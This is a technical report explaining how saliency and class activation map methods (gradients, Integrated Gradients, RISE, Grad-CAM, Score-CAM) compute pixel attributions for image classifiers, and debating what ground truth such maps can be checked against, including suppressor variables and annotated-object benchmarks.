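# Evaluating saliency and class activation maps: can pixel attributions be checked against ground truth?

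## What attribution maps are and how the main methods compute them

An attribution map, or saliency map, is an array of scores that represent how much each pixel or region of an image mattered to a model's output. Researchers usually display the array as a heatmap, with red for high scores and blue for low ones. The models are mostly image classifiers, programs that guess what is in a photograph. People make the maps because they can't understand a classifier by reading its weights directly. There may be millions of these numbers, and none is labeled with something like "wheel" or "fur".

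Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a typical use in *RISE*. A network had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, so they made a map for the class "cow". Because the high scores fell on the one black sheep, they suggested that the training data had contained few black sheep. This diagnosis is useful if the map is right, but nobody knew beforehand which pixels the network relied on, so they had nothing to compare the map with.

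In computer vision, "saliency" can also mean the prediction of where people will look in a picture. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) is about models built for that task, not about explaining a classifier. The two fields share some tools. For example, *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) follows earlier saliency work in comparing maps by their correlation. The most important difference for this report is that researchers can check predicted eye movements against recorded ones, but eye-tracking can't show whether an attribution map is right about what goes on inside a classifier.

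### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Researchers designed most attribution methods for convolutional neural networks, which pass these numbers through a series of layers. A convolutional layer contains many small filters. Each filter slides over the layer's input and computes a weighted sum at every position, producing a grid of values called an activation map. Each filter corresponds to one channel, which has one activation map per image. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows and replaces negative values with zero.

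Early filters respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. The activation maps also get smaller deeper in the network. In VGG-16, an older classifier used in many of these experiments, the last convolutional layer produces maps of only 14 by 14 cells.

The remaining layers boil these grids down to one raw score per class, called the logit and written $S_c$ for class $c$. A final step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities:

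$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the softmax divides by a sum over all classes, the probability of "cat" can rise simply because evidence for "dog" has disappeared. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits when generating images to match a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' logits. Some attribution methods use the logit and others use the probability, so $f(x)$ below stands for whichever one the method uses.

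An attribution map concerns one image, one model and one class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of contributions, one for each input value, relative to a baseline value or image that represents the absence of a feature. Many different attributions fit this definition. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to constrain them. Even if the scores must add up to 0.84, some 50,000 pixels can share that total in infinitely many ways, and each method is a rule for picking one of them.

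### Gradient methods

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the simplest rule. They began with a linear model, in which the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so that the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

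$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The score for pixel value $x_i$ is the rate at which the logit changes when $x_i$ changes very slightly. A colour pixel has three values, so its score is the largest of the three magnitudes. All the scores can be computed in one backward pass through the network, using the same chain-rule calculation as training.

Because the gradient measures only the effect of changing an input very slightly, it can miss an input's contribution to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for the output. This is usually called saturation.

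**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the logit. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that when zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on it. They add that the multiplication can copy edges from the photograph into the map when the gradient has none.

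**Integrated Gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a whole path instead of at one point. With $x'$ as the baseline image,

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real image in small steps, averages a pixel's gradient over those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel's value. In the one-input network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always add up to the change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the exact integral.

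The result then depends heavily on the baseline. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, because it contains no objects and the classifier's score on it is near zero. They concede that an image of pure noise signifies absence just as well, but prefer black partly because the attribution maps may be cleaner. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. The distance is zero wherever a pixel equals the baseline, so with a black baseline the black ball again gets zero attribution. The review by Wang and colleagues lists other candidates, including a blurred copy of the image, random pixels, and an average over many baselines, and finds drawbacks in each.

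**SmoothGrad** tackles a different complaint, which is that raw gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues moved from one image to another so close that a person could not tell them apart, and the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply on the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map $M_c$, repeat, and average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

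"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values worked well and that averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies changed little. The same averaging can be applied to any other gradient method. The paper acknowledges that the scattered pixels in the unsmoothed map might really be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide something true.

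**Guided Backpropagation**, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass itself. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) compares it with two relatives by what happens at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through only where the value entering the ReLU on the forward pass was positive. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, lets it through only where the backward signal is positive. Guided Backpropagation demands both:

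$$R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} > 0]$$

Here $z$ is the forward value, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the signal passed down. Suppose three units have forward values 2, −1 and 3 and receive backward signals −4, 5 and 6. Ordinary backpropagation passes on −4, 0 and 6, the deconvolutional network passes on 0, 5 and 6, and Guided Backpropagation passes on 0, 0 and 6. Guided Backpropagation produces crisp pictures, but they no longer show the derivative of the logit and cannot show evidence against a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, the pictures for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical.

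### Covering parts of the image

A more direct approach is to hide something and see what happens to the output. In **occlusion**, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used to find the parts of a scene that matter for classification, a patch slides across the image, and each position $p$ gets the drop in output that it causes:

$$a_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered})$$

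Petsiuk and colleagues ran a version with a 64-by-64-pixel window, moved 8 pixels at a time. If the window stays inside the frame, a 224-by-224-pixel image has 441 window positions, and the classifier runs once for each. The patch must have some colour, so this method also needs a baseline.

**RISE** (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), their own method, hides many places at once and at random. With masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ that dim parts of the image towards zero,

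$$a_i = \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M(i)]}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_j)\, M_j(i)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. The map is a sum of the random masks, each weighted by the classifier's output on the image it leaves visible. To make a mask, they switch each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, stretch the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper classifier. RISE needs no access to the network's insides, though the finite sample leaves some maps noisy.

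*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's score, ignoring the stretching, as the average prediction over the masks that include it. A score of zero on a RISE map therefore doesn't mean that a pixel is irrelevant. If masks hid pixels independently, a pixel that made no difference would still receive the overall average prediction, so scores are informative only when compared with others in the same map.

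LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It switches off random sets of patches and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Each patch's coefficient in that model is its score, so the map can be no finer than the patches.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all possible orders of adding features. Computing this exactly is infeasible for images, so SHAP approximates it, and the result depends on what the user substitutes for the absent features.

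### Class activation maps

The methods that recur most in the evaluation literature start from the activation maps of a late layer instead of from pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the original **class activation map**, or CAM, for networks with a particular ending. In these networks the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which reduces each activation map $A^k$ to a single number, and the logit is a weighted sum of those numbers with weights $w_k^c$. They used the same weights on the unpooled maps:

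$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k(u,v)$$

The original definition of CAM writes the pooling as a plain sum over positions and omits the bias term, so the values of $M_c$ over all cells $(u,v)$ add up exactly to the logit. A CAM is therefore an exact breakdown of the score across grid cells. Stretching the grid over the image involves guesswork, because a cell in a late layer responds to a wide region of the image, and the pixels directly beneath it are not necessarily the ones that influenced its value.

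Most networks do not end this way. To apply CAM to VGG-16 and others, Zhou and colleagues had to cut off the final layers and train the network again, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the restriction with **Grad-CAM**, which takes each channel's weight from the gradient of the logit:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k(u,v)}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

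$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. For a network like the one Zhou and colleagues used, these weights are the original CAM weights. The ReLU, which the original CAM did not have, sets cells with a negative total to zero because they probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes also highlighted other objects.

### A Grad-CAM map worked by hand

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and the class is "cat". The table gives the activation in each cell, the gradient of the cat logit with respect to that activation, and the resulting map. The numbers are invented.

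| Cell | Channel 1 activation | Channel 1 gradient | Channel 2 activation | Channel 2 gradient | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.0 | 3 | −1.4 | −1.5 | 0 |

Grad-CAM first averages the gradients in each channel. Channel 1's gradients sum to 2.0 over four cells, so its weight is 0.5. Channel 2's sum to −2.0, so its weight is −0.5. Grad-CAM then adds the activation maps using these weights. The top left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2 and the bottom left gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The two cells on the right are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero.

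In the top right cell, channel 2 is active and its gradient is 0.6, so a little more activation there would raise the cat logit. The finished map nevertheless gives the cell a zero. Grad-CAM keeps each channel's activations cell by cell but averages its gradients over all cells, which replaces the local gradient of 0.6 with the channel's mean of −0.5.

The last step is to stretch the grid to the size of the image. Bilinear upsampling fills in the new cells by blending their neighbours. If the image were 4 by 4 pixels and the corners kept their values, the rows would be 2, 1.33, 0.67, 0; then 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0; then 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0; and last 0.5, 0.33, 0.17, 0. Twelve of these sixteen scores are interpolated. With VGG-16, the same step spreads 196 values over 50,176 pixels, one for every block of 16 by 16. The blobs in a Grad-CAM heatmap get their smooth shape largely from this step, and they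 cannot outline anything much smaller than a block.

### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM

Later members of the family keep the weighted sum and change the weights. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted maps that would pick up several instances of an object in one picture. They use only the positive derivatives, each with its own coefficient $q$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{u,v} q^{kc}_{uv}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k(u,v)}\right)$$

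The coefficients come from higher-order derivatives of the output, which *FD-CAM* (2022) warns may be unstable to compute. In the worked example, channel 2 has one positive derivative, so a positive coefficient makes its weight positive and the map highlights the top right cell. The map highlights the bottom right cell more strongly because channel 2 is most active there, even though its gradient in that cell is −1.4.

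Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, distrusted gradients as weights altogether. They took three activation maps to which Grad-CAM had given weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, used each as a mask on the photograph, and found that the one with the highest weight raised the class score least. Score-CAM makes that experiment the method. It stretches each activation map to image size, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 (call the result $H^k$), multiplies the photograph by it, and runs the classifier on what is left:

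$$s_k = f(x \odot H^k) - f(x'), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

This requires one run per channel, or 512 runs for the last layer of VGG-16. The paper's formal definition uses $s_k$ itself as the weight, but the algorithm printed beside it adds the softmax across channels. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covered both animals with raw logits as weights, but only the cat with the softmax.

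Subtracting the same $f(x')$ from every channel's score doesn't change the softmax output, so the explicit baseline has no effect on the map. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) prints the formula with the original image's score in place of $f(x')$, which is harmless for the same reason. Masking dims pixels towards zero, so zero still acts as an implicit baseline. The softmax also prevents negative weights, so a channel that counts against the class still adds to the map, even if only a little, and the final ReLU has no effect when the activations have already passed through one.

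### Convincing pictures without an answer key

Many of these maps look right because they highlight what a person would point to, such as the cat's face or the bird's body. This is weak evidence that they are correct, since Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that an edge detector, which does not use the classifier, can produce similar pictures. Different methods also give different maps for the same prediction, even when the methods are carefully derived. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

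Two attribution methods can disagree even when the function is fully known, with no fact to determine which is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example without a neural network, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case to explain, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input is always the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline and so always sets the output. The Shapley calculation gives each input one half, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0, and whichever is raised second produces the whole increase. Both sets of attributions add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective".

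Maps of a trained network are harder to check, because the function it computes is not understood either. If a map highlights the leaf and not the butterfly, the method may be wrong, or the network may really use the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a bad method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms. Smilkov and colleagues stated that no ground truth existed for such maps and judged theirs by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. By that standard, an accurate map of a network that recognised gazelles by the surrounding grass would fail.

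## Three things "ground truth" can mean for an attribution map

An attribution map that highlights the grass around a gazelle can be right or wrong, depending on what counts as ground truth. Researchers have used three definitions: the object a person would mark in the image, the features statistically associated with the label in the data, and the features the model's output depends on.

To see how the three differ, suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Most of its pneumonia patients are on one ward, where the X-ray machine prints a small cross in the corner of every image, and the classifier learns to rely only on the cross. A radiologist marking the pneumonia outlines a cloudy patch in the lung. In the hospital's data, both the patch and the cross are associated with the label. A map that highlights only the cross is therefore wrong if ground truth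 means the radiologist's outline, partly right if it means the features associated with the label in the data, and fully right if it means the features the model uses.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a common reference for both terms, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An attribution map is faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it matches what a person would point to. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those people mark.

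In the X-ray example, a map that highlights the cross is faithful but implausible. A map that highlights the lung, which is plausible but unfaithful, does more harm because it would reassure the radiologist about a classifier that will fail at any hospital whose machines print no cross.

Real X-rays contain such marks. According to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, DeGrave and colleagues showed that COVID-19 detectors can rely on text markers and artifacts at the image border. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes one attention head, a component that sets how much a transformer draws on each patch of the image. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, this head concentrated on a corner and largely ignored the lungs. In one image, it put about a third of its attention on a single patch with printed text. This doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends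 on the text, since later layers may discard what the head picks up.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether implausible maps, such as those that highlight areas outside the chest, can warn of wrong predictions. It used 303,768 decisions from each of two models, at the hospital where the models were trained and at two others. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and added this measure to an error detector that already used the model's confidence. This raised the detector's area under the curve by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong predictions. For the convolutional network, the relation between a well-placed map and a correct prediction reversed from one hospital to another.

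Faithfulness is harder to measure, so researchers have to use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that, for language models, these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Features that help without being informative

The cross is part of the ground truth whether that means the features associated with the label or the features the model uses. A suppressor variable is part of it only in the second sense. It has no association with the label, but it improves predictions because it carries information about the noise in another feature.

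Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they eat. After an intake of 40, a healthy patient would average 101 and a diabetic one 141, so a patient with a reading of 140 has a chance of diabetes above 99%. After an intake of 110, the averages are 129 and 169, and the chance at the same reading is about 0.5%. A good diagnosis therefore depends heavily on carbohydrate intake, even though intake has no association with diabetes.

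An X-ray could contain a suppressor too. Suppose a strip at the edge of the image records the exposure, which varies from scan to scan and is unrelated to disease. A classifier could use the strip to correct for how bright the lungs look. The strip would then affect the model's output without being a sign of pneumonia.

### The argument from suppressors

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, build a general criticism of attribution methods on such cases. They first released the paper in 2024 and revised it in April 2026. Their central concept is the **statistical association property**. A method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when that feature has a statistical association with the label:

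$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score for feature $x_j$, $y$ is the label, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The arrow runs one way only, so a method may leave out informative features without violating the property. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People use attributions to diagnose models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to find out what to change in the world.
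2. All of these uses require the statistical association property.
3. The best possible model sometimes has to depend on suppressors.
4. Popular attribution methods give suppressors non-zero scores.
5. Therefore these methods lack the property, and people cannot rely on them for these uses.

Two small examples support premise 3. The simpler one, Example B, has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The label $Y$ is independent of $X_2$, and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. Adding the features gives $Y$ exactly, so the best linear model gives each a weight of 1, even though $X_2$ on its own is useless for predicting $Y$.

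In Example A the label $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the label. The best linear classifier, scaled so that its weights have length 1, is

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

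With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, $s_1/s_2$ is about 1.265 and $c\,s_1/s_2$ is about 1.012, so $\alpha$ is about 0.70 and the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The feature with no relation to the label gets the larger absolute weight.

When $\eta_2$ rises by 1, $\eta_1$ rises by 1.012 on average, so the classifier subtracts 1.012 times $x_2$ from $x_1$. This removes the part of the noise that the two features share and reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288. A classifier using $x_1$ alone would be right about 87% of the time. This one uses both features and is right about 97% of the time, even though no classifier could do better than chance with $x_2$ alone.

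For premise 4, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how a range of methods treat the two features in Example A. The table gives the scores for the numbers above. I calculated the Integrated Gradients and Pattern scores from the methods' definitions. The paper prints slightly different formulas for these two methods, but the differences don't affect which methods credit the suppressor.

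| Method | Score for $x_1$ (signal) | Score for $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.70 × $x_1$ | −0.71 × $x_2$ |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | 0.70 × $x_1$ | −0.71 × $x_2$ |
| Rise in squared error after dropping the feature | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature's values | 1.91 | 0.51 |
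| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the model's output) | 0.91 | 0 |

LIME fits a linear model to a classifier that is already linear, so it also roughly recovers the weights. Keeping only the highest scores doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor can score highest. With a correlation of 0.8 and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight would be 2.4 times that of the informative feature. Pattern gives the suppressor a score of zero because it uses the covariances in the data as well as the model. The model's output contains $x_2$ twice, once directly and once through the noise in $x_1$, and the two cancel over the whole data set.

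The fourth row matters for evaluation because dropping a feature and watching the error rise is a standard way to test whether a map is faithful. In Example A, this test confirms that the suppressor is important, so the maps that Haufe and colleagues object to would pass it. They conclude that attribution methods and the usual faithfulness metrics share a limitation.

### Does a highlighted feature have to be informative?

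Premises 3 and 4 are mathematics, at least for linear models. Premise 2 is where people disagree.

Haufe and colleagues defend it by considering different uses of attributions. A radiologist who sees that a cancer detector highlights tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss a good model. A researcher looking for genes behind a disease would waste time on a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, for a disease that is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for each sex diagnoses better, but its attributions then show an influence of sex, and a clinician could wrongly infer that sex is a risk factor. Similarly, a high score for sex in a hiring model could mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing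 the effect of sex from another measurement.

One objection is that the property applies to each feature separately. Martin and Haufe acknowledge this limit with the example of a label that is the product of two independent coin flips. Neither flip alone is associated with the product, yet together they determine it. (This works if the flips take the values −1 and +1, but not with the 0 and 1 that they print.) Such cases are common in images. Suppose a classifier must tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones, and the stripes are equally likely to start with black or white. Every pixel is black half of the time in both classes, so no pixel is associated with the label, and a method with the property couldn't highlight anything. Wilming and colleagues recognise the problem for object photographs, where the information may lie in how pixels relate to each other. The property is therefore too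 strict to be a general definition of importance for single pixels.

Another reply accepts the examples and rejects the standard. An attribution map is supposed to describe the model, and the model in Example A really does put a weight of −0.71 on $x_2$. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, explicitly choose this meaning. They distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour, and adopt the latter even where the model relies on spurious correlations. Their reference score for a part of the input is the change in output when they remove it:

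$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j)$$

On this view, a map that assigned zero to the exposure strip would be wrong. Cropping the strip from the images would lower the classifier's accuracy, and an engineer needs to know that. Wilming and colleagues grant that knowing what influences the model can be useful for debugging.

Haufe and colleagues answer that even "using a feature" is ambiguous. In one case from Example B, the label is 1 and $X_2$ is 3, so $X_1$ is −2 and the model's output is 1. If $X_2$ had naturally been 5, $X_1$ would have been −4 and the output would still have been 1. But if someone edits $X_2$ to 5 and leaves $X_1$ at −2, the output becomes 3. So whether the output depends on $X_2$ is determined by whether we count natural changes, which also change $X_1$, or edits to $X_2$ alone.

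Their stronger rejoinder is that most people who look at a heatmap want to know whether to trust a diagnosis, whether a model is biased, or what causes a disease, and they read the highlighted region as evidence about these things. That is a good reason to be careful with maps, but the score of −0.71 is still a correct description of the classifier. The mistake comes when a reader takes it as a description of the disease. This literature often calls the score a "false positive", which is right only if the score is judged against the data rather than the model.

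Readers can't avoid the mistake by looking more closely at the map. A high score on the corner of an X-ray could reflect a printed cross that gives away the ward and makes the classifier unsafe elsewhere, or a strip that corrects the exposure and makes the classifier better. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found the same problem with watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs. For five attribution methods, whether the watermark had been informative or just noise in training explained at most 3% of the variation in how strongly the maps emphasised it.

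### Tests on linear data

Wilming and colleagues turned Example A into a benchmark of 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separates the two classes appears as blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varies independently of the class, appears in the upper left and upper right. Random noise covers the whole image. The upper right corner is a suppressor because it contains no information about the class and yet a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left.

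They trained linear classifiers on these images and scored each map by how well it separated the signal pixels from the rest, where 0.5 again meant guessing and 1 meant perfect separation. At the strongest signal the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but LIME and two methods that shuffle pixel values levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network as shares of "relevance", did moderately well. Pattern and three related methods came close to 1. Some of the weaker methods gave the upper right corner, which had no signal, higher scores than the lower left, which had only signal.

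These results show that suppressors affect the maps of many methods, not only the gradient, but they don't show that LIME misdescribes the classifier. The benchmark's ground truth is the signal in the data, so a perfectly accurate report of the classifier's weights would lose points for every suppressor pixel. Pattern was also almost certain to win, because in linear data a pixel's covariance with the label determines whether it belongs to the ground truth. Wilming and colleagues also found that for two of the winners, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the map for a single image closely matched the method's average map and barely resembled the image itself. This suggests that the methods mostly reflected the training data as a whole, which does little to explain why the model classified a particular image as it did.

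Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to carry the idea over to non-linear models and single images. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation of the model around the image, such as the one LIME produces. It then goes through the training data, gives more weight to examples that resemble the image, and computes how each feature varies together with the output of that approximation:

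$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the output of the linear approximation and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable. PatternLocal uses $\tilde{y}$ instead of the true label because using the label would produce an explanation of the task, not the model. In a non-linear toy problem with one suppressor, LIME and the gradient gave the suppressor a substantial score and PatternLocal gave it almost none. The proof that PatternLocal's score is exactly zero assumes that the examples near the image have the same covariances as the whole data set, which may not be true of a small neighbourhood.

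On synthetic images with known signal pixels, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods in most of the non-linear tasks. But plain edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved and rotated against a background of correlated noise. The method also needs training data in which the same position means roughly the same thing from image to image. Brain scans come close to meeting this requirement, unlike holiday photographs.

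### Which meaning suits which use

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between two versions of the Shapley value depends on the application. The versions differ in how they fill in absent features. The interventional version breaks the link between the present and absent features, so a feature that the model never uses always gets zero. The observational, or conditional, version fills in absent features with values that fit the ones present, so it can credit a feature that the model has never received. For example, body mass index got a share of the credit in a model of five-year mortality that did not include it, because it is correlated with features such as waist size.

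When a bank refuses someone a loan, Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model, since the model made the decision. They trained a model on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by their attribution scores, and replaced the features with their average values one by one in that order. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the observational one. For biology, they recommend being true to the data. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes, even when the model used only some of them.

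*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) makes a similar practical distinction, with interventional values for a court and conditional values for a hospital, but it rejects the labels and holds that conditional values are true to both the data and the model. The mortality example counts against that claim, since a score for a variable that the model never receives can't describe the model alone. Conditional values also don't meet Haufe and colleagues' standard, because the suppressor in Example A also has a nonzero conditional Shapley value, as $x_2$ becomes informative once $x_1$ is known.

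Each version also has a drawback. Sarpong and Commey consider interventional values natural for debugging and conditional values natural for measuring predictive importance. They also mention the complaint that interventional values test the model on combinations of features that never occur. Any image method that blanks out half of a lung has the same problem.

The table matches common uses of attribution maps with the ground truth that each one needs.

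| Use | Ground truth |
|---|---|
| Locating an object in an image | The annotated object |
| Predicting how an edit to the image would change the output | The model |
| Finding possible signs of a disease for further study | The data |
| Detecting a shortcut, such as the printed cross | The model and the data together |
| Choosing a treatment | None of the three |

Treating an illness requires knowing its causes. Haufe and colleagues point out that suppressing a symptom may change a model's output without changing the illness. To identify a shortcut, the engineer has to establish that the classifier depends on the cross and that the cross is associated with pneumonia in the training data. The engineer also has to know that other hospitals' machines don't print a cross, and neither the model nor the data contains that information.

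## Comparing maps with objects that people have marked

Marked objects are the easiest ground truth to obtain, because computer vision already has large collections of photographs in which people have drawn boxes or outlines around objects. Two that appear again below are PASCAL VOC, with 20 kinds of object, and COCO, with 80. To test an attribution method, researchers use it to produce, for example, a map for the class "cat" on a photograph that contains a cat, then measure how well the map matches the marked region.

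### Three ways to score a match

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the **pointing game**, which uses only the highest-scoring pixel of a map. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies on a marked object of the right class, and a miss otherwise. A method's accuracy for one class is the share of hits, and its overall score is the average over classes. They gave the method the class to locate, so the classifier's mistakes didn't count against the map. They also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, because some maps were very coarse.

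The **energy-based pointing game**, which came out with Score-CAM, uses the whole map. For a map without negative scores, it is the share of the total that falls inside the marked region $R$:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

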